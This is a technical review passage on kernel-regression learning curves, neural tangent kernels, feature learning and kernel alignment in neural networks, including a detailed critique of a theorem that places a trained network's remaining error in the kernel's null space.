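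Simon and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from a large sample of training data. They predicted learnability and test error for two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10, and for eigenmodes on a circle, a sphere and lists of ±1 entries. In every case, the predictions agreed well with the results from kernel regression and from networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. On the three artificial domains, they measured the learnability of many modes with 8 and with 64 examples. When they divided each eigenvalue by κ, all the measurements fell on one S-shaped curve, as the formula λ/(λ + κ) predicts. They left larger tests to later work, partly because of the computation needed.

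Calculations like these explain a learning curve more than they forecast it, because anyone with enough labels to estimate the target's coefficients could use the same labels to measure the curve directly. The formula also shows which modes are responsible for the remaining error and gives the curves for other ridge values and noise levels without further training.

### Predictions from less information

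Generalised cross-validation comes closer to a real forecast because it estimates test error from the training data alone. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested it on kernels taken from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. One network had random parameters, and the others were pretrained on ImageNet. Across five image datasets and many ridge values and training-set sizes, more than 90% of the predictions had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09.

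The correlation between predicted and actual test error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999 across the datasets. An estimate that used only the kernel's eigenvalues had correlations with the actual error ranging from 0.08 to 0.98. An estimate based on the norm of the fitted function had negative correlations, from −0.79 to −0.48, because the norm grew as the dataset got larger while the test error fell.

Generalised cross-validation was slightly less accurate with small ridges, and the error bound Wei and colleagues proved grows without limit as the ridge shrinks to zero. The statistic also gives only the total test error. Wei and colleagues showed that regression on noisy labels is the limit of a series of noise-free problems with increasingly complex targets, and that the same construction covers targets the model cannot express. An accurate estimate therefore does not show how much of the error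 is null energy.

The method in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* avoids computing a kernel matrix. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, which include the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the training kernels of very wide fully connected networks. The first ingredient is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which gives the main directions of variation and the variance γᵢ along each. The predicted eigenmodes are products of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. If a mode has degree αᵢ in direction i and total degree ℓ, its predicted eigenvalue is

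λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where c_ℓ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input.

For example, let c₁ = c₂ = 1, and let the data have variance 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. The linear mode in the first direction has eigenvalue 0.1, the quadratic mode in that direction has 0.01, and the linear mode in the second direction has 0.001. The kernel therefore needs fewer examples to learn the quadratic function of the first direction than the linear function of the second.

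The second ingredient is the target's coefficients on these polynomials. These still have to come from labels, but the same set works for every kernel. With both ingredients, the method predicted learning curves on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR10. For polynomial functions of ImageNet pictures, it also predicted how many examples would reduce the error to 0.5.

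The approximation breaks down if the kernel is too narrow for the data, because c_ℓ then falls too slowly with degree. For the Laplacian and ReLU kernels, it also becomes less accurate when the data vary in few directions. The data must be roughly Gaussian. Accuracy was highest on CIFAR, which has the most complex images, and declined from there to SVHN, MNIST and then tabular data.

| Source | Measured beforehand | Predicted |
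|---|---|---|
| Canatar and colleagues | eigenmodes and target coefficients on the dataset | test error at each training-set size |
| Simon and colleagues | eigenvalues and coefficients from a large labelled sample | learnability and test error, for kernels and networks |
| Wei and colleagues | kernel matrix and labels of the training set only | test error of that particular fit |
| *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* | input covariance and polynomial coefficients of the target | eigenmodes and learning curves for many kernels |

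### Networks of finite width

A network can follow the formulas if it is wide enough for its training set. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear function of 25 inputs. Its test error matched the prediction up to a certain sample size and then departed from it, while regression with the training kernel still matched. They attribute the departure to the network's random initial parameters, which add to the error when the width is finite. This is consistent with the finding of Lee and colleagues that larger datasets need wider networks. The necessary width can still be small, and in one experiment by Simon and colleagues the formulas worked well for networks only 20 units wide.

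Simon and colleagues also used the formulas to explain an observation from 2020 about networks of practical size. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that, after a given number of training steps, a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set unless the network has already fitted that set. In kernel regression, a ridge δ has much the same effect as stopping training at a time τ = n/δ. The equation for κ then has two regimes:

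- Early in training, κ is about 1/τ, so the test error depends on the training time and hardly at all on n.
- Late in training, κ is close to its value at zero ridge, so the error depends on n and no longer on the training time.

Kernel regression on two-class MNIST followed the predicted curves, including the time at which the curves for different n separate. A residual network on CIFAR10 showed the same pattern, but the match is only qualitative because Simon and colleagues did not calculate the network's predicted curves from its own kernel.

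### Networks compared with their initial kernels

The gap in test error between a practical network and its initial kernel can widen as the training set grows. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares a convolutional network with two kernel models trained with the same optimiser to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. One kernel model used the network's own initial kernel, and the other used its infinite-width limit. Each model's test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

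| Model | β | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel of the network | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Network | 0.307 | 10-fold |

The result held across training setups. The network's β stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when the experimenters changed the width, learning rate or optimiser. When they trained to the end instead of stopping at the best moment, β was 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel.

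With 4,000 examples, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was stronger on a second task, telling odd from even house-number digits with 1,000 examples, where Vyas and colleagues could train wider networks. They chose a parameter scaling that makes the kernel fixed at infinite width, but under other scalings even an infinitely wide network can learn features. They also compared each network only with its own kernels, so a different fixed kernel might have done better.

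The size of the gap depends on the target. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a residual network and its initial kernel had similar learning curves on CIFAR10 up to about 10,000 examples. On a "staircase" function, a fully connected network beat its kernel by orders of magnitude once it had more than about 1,000 examples. The inputs were lists of 30 entries, each +1 or −1, and the target was

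z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₀z₄ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇.

These terms can be put in an order in which each introduces exactly one new input.

The conservation law explains why the initial kernel fails on the last term. There are 2,035,800 products of seven different inputs, and the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network learns them all equally well on average. With 20,000 examples, each has a learnability of at most 0.0098, so the last term alone adds at least 0.98 to the kernel's test error. With the same number of examples, one trained network reached a total test loss of 0.0000002.

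### How the labels change the kernel

A network with two inputs is enough to show how training can remove a function from the null space. Take

f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and start from a = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The training kernel is

k(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a² x·x′.

The initial kernel is x₁x₁′, so x₁ has eigenvalue 1 and x₂ is in the population null space. If the target is x₁ + x₂, regression with this kernel can learn only x₁, however many examples it has.

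The network learns the whole target. Since the target is correlated with x₁, gradient descent increases a. The second term of the kernel then gives x₂ a positive eigenvalue, so w₂ can grow too. With unlimited data and very small steps, training ends at a = w₁ = w₂ = 1. The final kernel has eigenvalue 3 for the target, x₁ + x₂, and eigenvalue 1 for x₁ − x₂.

The labels determine whether x₂ leaves the null space. If the target is x₂ alone, the gradient is zero at the start and the network learns nothing. If the target is x₁ + x₂, the x₁ term makes the x₂ term learnable. The terms of a staircase function can help make one another learnable in a similar way.

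Researchers call this kind of change kernel alignment, because it moves more of the target into modes with large eigenvalues. The idea of comparing a kernel with a set of labels dates from 2001, according to the short history in *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026). A common measure is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Its largest possible value is 1. In the two-input example, with averages over all inputs in place of sums over a sample, A rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

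Wei and colleagues measured a similar effect of pretraining on real images. If a kernel's i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−1−γ) and the target's mean square along mode i falls as i^(−1−α), the share of the target beyond the n-th mode falls as n^(−α). The test error with n training examples falls at the same rate if the labels have no noise and the ridge is well chosen. Wei and colleagues estimated γ and α from training data and compared the estimated α with the actual fall in test error.

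| Dataset and network | Kernel | γ | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers | random start | 0.657 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers | pretrained | 0.353 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR10, 18 layers | random start | 0.535 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR10, 18 layers | pretrained | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | random start | 0.482 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
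| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | pretrained | 0.257 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The pretrained kernels' eigenvalues decay more slowly than the initial kernels', so their learnability is spread over more modes. Their error still falls faster with more data because more of the target lies in the leading modes. On CIFAR10, if the measured rates continued to hold, halving the error would take about 130,000 times as many examples with the initial kernel and about 70 times as many with the pretrained one.

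Kernel regression with a pretrained network's training kernel can also predict nearly as well as the network does after further training. Wei and colleagues compared test error rates for three ways of using a network pretrained on ImageNet: training all its parameters further, kernel regression with its training kernel, and linear regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer.

| Dataset | Further training | Pretrained kernel | Last layer only |
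|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The kernel in this comparison was fixed before the network saw any labels from the new task, as the formulas require. A kernel learned by training on the same task already contains information from the labels, so its good performance needs a separate explanation.

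Vyas and colleagues studied kernels of that second type. They trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million examples, then used each network's final kernel to fit 500 examples. The kernels kept improving as the networks' training sets grew. But when they took the final kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of examples and used it to fit more data, its error fell more slowly than the network's. The kernel also continued to improve through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that it changes quickly and then settles after a few passes through the data.

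In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 and tracked the kernel's whole spectrum using two measures, the sum of its eigenvalues and its effective rank (roughly the number of eigenvalues that dominate). The sum grew throughout training, while the effective rank fell for most of it. At the point of lowest test loss, giving a small network more data led to a lower effective rank, whereas widening a network trained on little data generally led to a higher one. Adding data and adding width reduced the test loss at about the same rate, so a lower effective rank is not in itself a sign of better generalisation.

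In the same experiments, feature learning faded as the networks became very wide. Nikolaou and colleagues estimate that it persisted only up to a width less than a tenth of that of typical large language models. Their estimate covers only small image networks with one standard initialisation, so it does not show that language models are in the fixed-kernel regime.

*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) tracks the kernel's null space in networks that learn parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The data came from a known function, so the researchers could test how well the kernel's leading eigenvectors reconstructed it. The reconstruction error dropped sharply once they included eigenvectors that had emerged during training, such as the sixth and seventh. But the analysis groups small eigenvalues with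 zero ones, so the new eigenvectors may have been slow at the start rather than strictly null.

Even when a network learns features, its initial kernel can still influence what it learns first. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* trained three-layer, feature-learning networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time. The training time needed to reach an error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue as predicted from the data covariance. With a fixed kernel, the time would be proportional to 1/λ. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn in these networks, compared with 100 times as long with a fixed kernel.

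There is still no general formula for the final kernel. In their review, Li and colleagues propose a simplified model in which training can rotate and rescale the modes, but they offer it as a starting point for theory, without guarantees for real networks.

### When a changed kernel does not help

A kernel can change a lot without improving predictions. Göring and colleagues argue that theories of feature learning mostly measure how strongly a network's internal representation changes, which is separate from whether the change helps on new data. They measure the benefit as the initial kernel's test error minus the network's.

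Their main experiment compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, from which no network can learn to generalise. They reason that any measure linked to generalisation should differ between the two. One measure, 1 minus the similarity between the initial and final kernels, gave similar values for true and shuffled labels on CIFAR10. On the staircase function, the values differed from about 3,000 examples onwards, but the difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100. They report that this rescaling hardly affected the test error, but elsewhere they describe the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable after the rescaling. The two claims are hard to reconcile.

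A second measure counts how many eigenmodes of the last hidden layer are needed to capture 95% of the learned function. It also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones on either task.

The kernel formulas suggest why these measures fail. The first does not use the target, and the second compares the kernel with the function the network has learned. A network trained on shuffled labels can align its kernel with those labels, but test error depends on alignment with the true function. Results in the paper's appendix support this explanation. When Göring and colleagues used the target instead of the learned function in the second measure, it closely tracked test error on staircase functions. They also found that the target's cumulative power in the initial kernel's modes correctly predicted that this kernel would do better on CIFAR10 than on the staircase function.

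The experiments are therefore good evidence against explaining generalisation by the size of the kernel's change, but not against explaining it by alignment with the target. Shuffled labels are also an extreme comparison, and a measure that doesn't distinguish them from true labels might still be related to test error among networks trained on true labels. In practice, though, measuring alignment with the true function requires labels from outside the training set, which could be used to measure test error directly.

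Changing the alignment on purpose gives more direct evidence of its effect. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) does this in an experiment on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts held-out examples well. For the first 3,000 updates, an extra objective pushed the network's kernel towards a 97-by-97 table of label similarities, computed from a teacher network on the training examples. Training then continued without the extra objective. The network began to predict the held-out examples earlier than it did without the intervention.

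This supports the idea that early alignment speeds up generalisation, at least on this task. However, the experiment used a single split of 4,753 examples, and matching the whole table changed several components of the kernel at once. The teacher also supplied information that a network normally has to learn without one.

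## The claim that the remaining error lies in the null space

An exact identity relates a trained network to all the kernels it had during training. Guo and colleagues build on this identity to argue that, once training has converged, the remaining error lies close to the population null space of the final kernel. The argument can work for training on unlimited data, but it fails for a network that has fitted a finite training set exactly, because such a fit meets the theorem's convergence condition however badly the network predicts on other inputs.

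### An exact formula for a changing kernel

Let k_t be the training kernel at time t, so that k_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_t)·∇f(x′; θ_t). Let rᵢ(t) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ_t) be the residual, the part of the i-th label that the network does not yet fit. Gradient descent in continuous time on the mean squared training error changes the parameters at the rate

dθ/dt = (2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θ_t).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate (2/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(t) k_t(x, xᵢ). Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

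f(x; θ_t) = f(x; θ₀) + (2/n) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ rᵢ(s) k_s(x, xᵢ) ds.

With squared loss, the trained output is the initial output plus the sum of the training residuals, each weighted by the kernel at the time the residual changed the parameters. For other losses, the derivative of the loss replaces the residual. The derivation requires only that the model be differentiable, so it holds for any width or architecture.

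Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rearranged this identity into a weighted sum of path kernels. The path kernel between x and xᵢ is the integral of k_s(x, xᵢ) over training. Each path kernel's weight is proportional to the average of the residual rᵢ(s) over training, weighted by k_s(x, xᵢ). The weight therefore depends on the test input x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same weight for a training example at every test input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that only the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine.

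The earlier two-input network, f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), shows the difference. It starts again from a = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, but this time it is trained on the single input (1, 1) with label 2. Training ends at about a = 1.09, w₁ = 1.42 and w₂ = 0.42. The table compares its predictions with those of kernel regression trained on the same example.

| Test input | Trained network | Initial kernel | Final kernel |
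|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.54 | 2 | 1.32 |
| (0, 1) | 0.46 | 0 | 0.68 |

Neither kernel reproduces the network. After long training, Domingos's formula weights the single training example about 1.75 times as heavily for the test input (1, 0) as for (0, 1). The kernel between (0, 1) and the training input starts at zero and grows later, when the residual is already smaller.

The identity is too weak to support Domingos's conclusion that deep networks essentially memorise their examples and match new inputs against them, which he takes to cast doubt on the common view that they discover new representations of the data. The identity also holds when this network learns the target x₁ + x₂ from many examples, although the network's initial kernel can express only multiples of x₁. What the network can learn depends on how the kernel changes, which the identity does not specify.

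A short note, *gradient descent and kernel machines*, argues that gradient descent is a kernel machine only if training starts near the solution. The identity holds without this condition, but the objection is reasonable if "kernel machine" means one with a fixed kernel, because a nonlinear network's kernel generally stays nearly constant only if the parameters barely move.

### Finite steps and other optimisers

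Real training takes steps of finite size, so for gradient descent with learning rates η₁, η₂ and so on, Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over steps. They show that the resulting error is of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this error by averaging the test input's gradient along the straight line between successive parameter settings, while keeping the training gradients fixed during each step. The trained model is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per step.

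Most practitioners also compute each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Guo and colleagues approximate SGD and three of its variants with random processes in continuous time, then derive a formula for the network's expected output over the random batches. In the table, η is the learning rate.

| Optimiser | Change to Domingos's formula | Error |
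|---|---|---|
| SGD | averages over random batches | order η |
| SGD with momentum | also includes past residuals, with exponentially fading weight | order η |
| RMSprop | rescales each parameter's gradient by the recent size of its gradients | order η |
| Adam | combines the fading memory with the rescaling | order √η |

Halving the learning rate halves an error of order η but reduces one of order √η by only about 29%. Adam's error is larger because its memory feeds batch noise back into the parameters. The results for RMSprop and Adam assume that these methods average past gradients over more steps as η shrinks. Practitioners usually keep the averaging settings fixed, so the theorems do not quite describe what they do.

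*An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, 2026) gives the next term in the expansion. For plain gradient descent, this term has the same form as the original sum, but with the kernel reweighted by the curvature of the training loss and a factor of η/2. SGD adds another term of order η, which combines the batch noise with the curvature of the network's output. The remaining error is of order η².

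### The null-space theorem

Let Δ = f* − f be the target minus the network at the end of training, and let T be the kernel operator built from the network's gradients at that point. Guo and colleagues' theorem states that, as the learning rate η shrinks to zero, the probability that Δ lies within any given distance of the null space of T approaches 1. The theorem assumes squared error and a training run that has become stationary, meaning the expected loss changes at a rate of order η or less.

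The core of the proof is a short calculation for gradient descent on the population loss E[Δ²], the mean squared error over the whole input distribution. The output then changes at the rate 2TΔ, so the error changes at the rate

d/dt E[Δ²] = −2E[Δ · 2TΔ] = −4 Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ²,

where dᵢ is the coefficient of Δ on eigenmode i. No term in the sum is negative. The error can therefore stop falling only when dᵢ = 0 for every mode with a positive eigenvalue, which means that Δ lies in the null space.

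The published proof contains a sign error. One line has a factor of −2 where the preceding line gives +2, and the rate comes out as +4 Σ λᵢdᵢ², which would mean that gradient descent on the population loss increases that loss. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the proof uses only the fact that the rate is zero at the end.

### An exact fit is stationary whatever its test error

The more serious problem is the choice of loss. Training minimises the average error on n fixed examples, but the proof takes the gradient from the population loss. With the training loss, the test error changes at the rate

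d/dt E[Δ²] = −(4/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (TΔ)(xᵢ).

This rate can be positive, for example when a network is fitting label noise, but it is zero once every training residual rᵢ is zero, whatever Δ is at other inputs.

The circle example with training inputs 0 and π is a counterexample. If the target is sin t, both labels are zero, so a model that starts from zero already fits them and training doesn't change it. Yet the whole error lies in the sample null space and none of it in the population null space.

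The loss used in the proof is appropriate if training never uses the same example twice. It is also nearly right if the training set is so large relative to the model that the training and population gradients are almost equal. Models in these settings typically do not fit noisy labels exactly, so the theorem does not explain why networks that do fit them exactly can still predict well.

### Small eigenvalues look like zero

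Even if training does follow the population loss, the proof shows only that Σ λᵢdᵢ² is small. This sum can be small even when the error along a mode with a tiny eigenvalue is large. For example, if Δ has a mean square of 1 and consists of a single mode with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶, the sum is 10⁻⁶, but the distance from Δ to the null space is 1, the largest possible for a function of that size.

With a learning rate of 0.001, the error in this example changes so slowly that training would appear to have converged. If the kernel stayed fixed, halving the error would take about 170 million steps.

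The conclusion would follow if every positive eigenvalue were at least some fixed number g > 0. The squared distance from Δ to the null space would then be at most Σ λᵢdᵢ²/g. The circle kernel has such a gap, with g = ⅛. The kernel of an infinitely wide network generally does not, because it has infinitely many positive eigenvalues and they shrink towards zero. A finite network has finitely many positive eigenvalues at any one parameter setting, so it has a gap there. But the theorem takes a limit over training runs that end at different settings, so the same g must work for all of them.

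The theorem also keeps the total training time fixed while the learning rate η shrinks. In that limit, SGD approaches gradient descent in continuous time, which on a smooth loss reaches a stationary point in finite time only if it starts at one. The assumption of stationarity therefore fails in every other case. Letting the training time grow as η shrinks would avoid this, but the proof would then also have to show that the error of the continuous-time approximation stays small over increasingly long runs.

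### The network's own component in the null space

Guo and colleagues also say that the target's energy in the null space drives the error. This claim needs a further condition, because the null component of Δ is the target's null component minus the network's. Consider the model f(x) = x² + bx, where only b is trained and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. The target 2x has no energy in the null space. Training sets b to 2 and leaves the error −x², which lies entirely in the null space of the kernel xx′.

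Most regression networks do meet the condition, for a reason that Courtois and colleagues give in a different context. If the last layer is linear and trainable, the derivative of the output with respect to each of its weights is the hidden feature that this weight multiplies. The output is therefore itself a linear combination of the network's gradient components:

f(x; θ) = ∇f(x; θ)·v,

where v contains the last layer's weights and bias, with zeros for all other parameters. Every function in the population null space has zero average product with the gradient, so it also has zero average product with f. The condition can fail if training leaves the last layer fixed or if the output passes through a further nonlinear function.

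This gives a lower bound that needs neither convergence nor unlimited data. At any moment in training, the test error of a network with a trainable linear last layer is

E[Δ²] = (null energy of the target) + Σ dᵢ²,

where the sum covers the modes with positive eigenvalues and both parts refer to the kernel at that moment. The null energy is therefore always a lower limit on the error. The theorem of Guo and colleagues would make the second part vanish, but with a finite sample it can be much larger than the first.

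The null energy in this formula also depends on where training ended, not only on the task. If the two-input network starts with a, w₁ and w₂ all equal to zero, every gradient is zero and the parameters never change. Every function is then in the null space, so the whole target x₁ + x₂ counts as null energy. The same network learns that target completely if it starts from a = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Guo and colleagues call the null component of the target an "irreducible residual", but it is irreducible only while the kernel stays fixed.

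### Smoothness and ReLU networks

The theorem requires the network's output to be a smooth function of its parameters, which excludes ReLU networks. Guo and colleagues discuss this restriction for their SGD formula. A ReLU network is smooth as long as the same units stay active for each input, but training can repeatedly cross the boundaries where a unit switches on or off, and Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work. This is probably the least damaging of the theorem's restrictions, since other methods already give guarantees for wide ReLU networks in the fixed-kernel regime. However, their own ReLU experiments fall outside the theorem.

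### What survives with a finite sample

With unlimited data and a fixed kernel, the claim is correct in the limit of long training. A network started from zero approaches the best approximation to the target that the kernel can express, and the remaining error is the target's null energy. If the kernel changes during training, the error equals the target's null energy under the final kernel, provided the data is still unlimited and the network has a trainable linear last layer and reaches a stationary point.

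A weaker version of the claim holds for finite samples early in training. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) compares a wide network trained on n examples with an ideal kernel method trained on unlimited data. In the ideal method, the error along a mode with eigenvalue λ is e^(−λt) times its initial value after time t, under the paper's scaling of the loss. At t = 100, less than 0.01% of the initial error remains for λ = 0.1, about 37% for λ = 0.01 and about 90% for λ = 0.001. The remaining error is therefore concentrated in modes with eigenvalues below roughly 1/t, including the null modes.

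They prove that the real network's error over all inputs stays close to this ideal up to a chosen stopping time if the network is wide enough and the sample large enough. For twice the stopping time at the same accuracy on a given mode, the theorem requires about 4 times as many examples and 16 times the width, up to logarithmic factors. It covers deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks that have smooth activations, start from zero output and train on noise-free labels. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar comparison between smooth deep networks trained by SGD and the infinite-width kernel method.

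For a fixed sample, Bowman and Montúfar's bound grows with training time, so it does not describe a network trained until it fits every example. By then the error can include the effects of fitting noise, as well as modes with large eigenvalues that happen not to show up in the sample, as in the sin t example.

### A neuron that never trains

To illustrate their theorem, Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with a ReLU network of six hidden neurons,

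f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ).

The training inputs were 100 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.98. In one run, all six thresholds bᵢ started at 1, inside the training range. In another, one threshold started at 2, just above the largest training input. That neuron output zero for every training input, so its gradient was always zero and training never changed its threshold or output weight. The neuron became active at test inputs above 2, and the test loss stayed higher in this run than in the first.

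The untrained neuron was detected by comparing the ranks of two matrices of gradients, one for the training inputs alone and one for the training and test inputs together. The second matrix had a higher rank, so some test gradients were not linear combinations of the training gradients. When all six thresholds started inside the training range, the two ranks were equal throughout training.

This rank gap is a useful warning that a prediction depends on parameters the training data did not determine, but it does not measure how wrong the prediction is. Suppose the five trained neurons learn the line exactly, as a single neuron with output weight 2 and threshold −0.5 could do. At x = 3 the correct answer is 7, and the network predicts 7 + a₆, where a₆ is the sixth neuron's initial output weight. If a₆ is zero, the prediction is right, but the rank gap remains because the derivative with respect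 to a₆ is still 1 at x = 3. The comparison between the two runs is also imperfect, because one network trained six neurons and the other only five.

The experiment does not illustrate the population null space either. If the input distribution extends beyond 2, the function max(0, x − 2) is one of the network's gradient components, so the kernel can express it. The function is in the sample null space only because no training input was greater than 2. One training example at x = 3 would be enough to start adjusting the sixth neuron. If the distribution ends at 1.98, max(0, x − 2) is zero at every possible input and has no effect on the test error.

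### Unseen digits, printed digits and letters

The image experiments also use test inputs from outside the training distribution. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, then mapped the gradients for all ten digits in two dimensions. After training, the digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters but 5 to 9 did not, which is unsurprising because the network never received labels distinguishing 5 to 9 from one another. Such a map shows which inputs the network treats as similar, but it does not measure prediction error.

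Another network trained on handwritten digits was tested on ten printed images of each digit. Guo and colleagues describe performance outside the training domain as poor, but the counts Morel presents show that the network classified 77 of the 100 printed digits correctly, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. It got six of the ten images right for each of the digits 6, 7 and 9, and eight or nine for every other digit. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients. But with ten images per digit, a difference between six and eight correct could easily be chance.

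The gradients of handwritten digits had low similarity to those of the letters M, N, U, V and A, and the similarities showed no pattern by digit. A digit classifier has no correct output for a letter, so there is no test error to explain in this case.

The experiments with unseen digits, printed digits and letters all test a network on inputs that differ in kind from its training data. The theorem uses a single input distribution for both the kernel operator and the error, so it does not cover such changes. To test the theorem, one could draw new inputs from the training distribution and measure how much of the network's error falls on modes with eigenvalues near zero, which none of these experiments does.

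### Learning to fill in shapes

Courtois and colleagues also studied inputs unlike the training data, using tasks with a known exact solution. In one task, a convolutional network had to fill in the outline of a connected shape. A simple rule solves this by moving along each row of pixels and switching between outside and inside at each crossing of the outline. The training set had 10,000 images and the test set 1,000. The overlap between predicted and true shapes, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 99.80%. On one much more intricate shape it was only 51%, so the network had not learned the general rule.

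They then reduced the problem to one dimension. Each input was a sequence of 128 zeros and ones, and each output indicated whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. They designed a network that could compute this exactly if given suitable weights, and trained it on 10,000 sequences from a set of about 10¹⁴. Narrow versions never reached the exact solution unless their weights started very close to it. A larger variant with extra layers came close after training on sequences with ten ones. Its error was about 0.001 on new sequences with ten ones and about 0.01 on sequences with twenty.

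Courtois and colleagues take these failures as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. But one of their own results goes against it, because a wide enough version of the designed network found the exact solution from an ordinary random start. After training on sequences with ten ones, its error on 100,000 sequences with twenty ones was about 10⁻⁷. Domingos's identity is compatible with both outcomes because it doesn't restrict which function training reaches. Explaining why one network found the rule and another did not would require knowing how their kernels changed during training.
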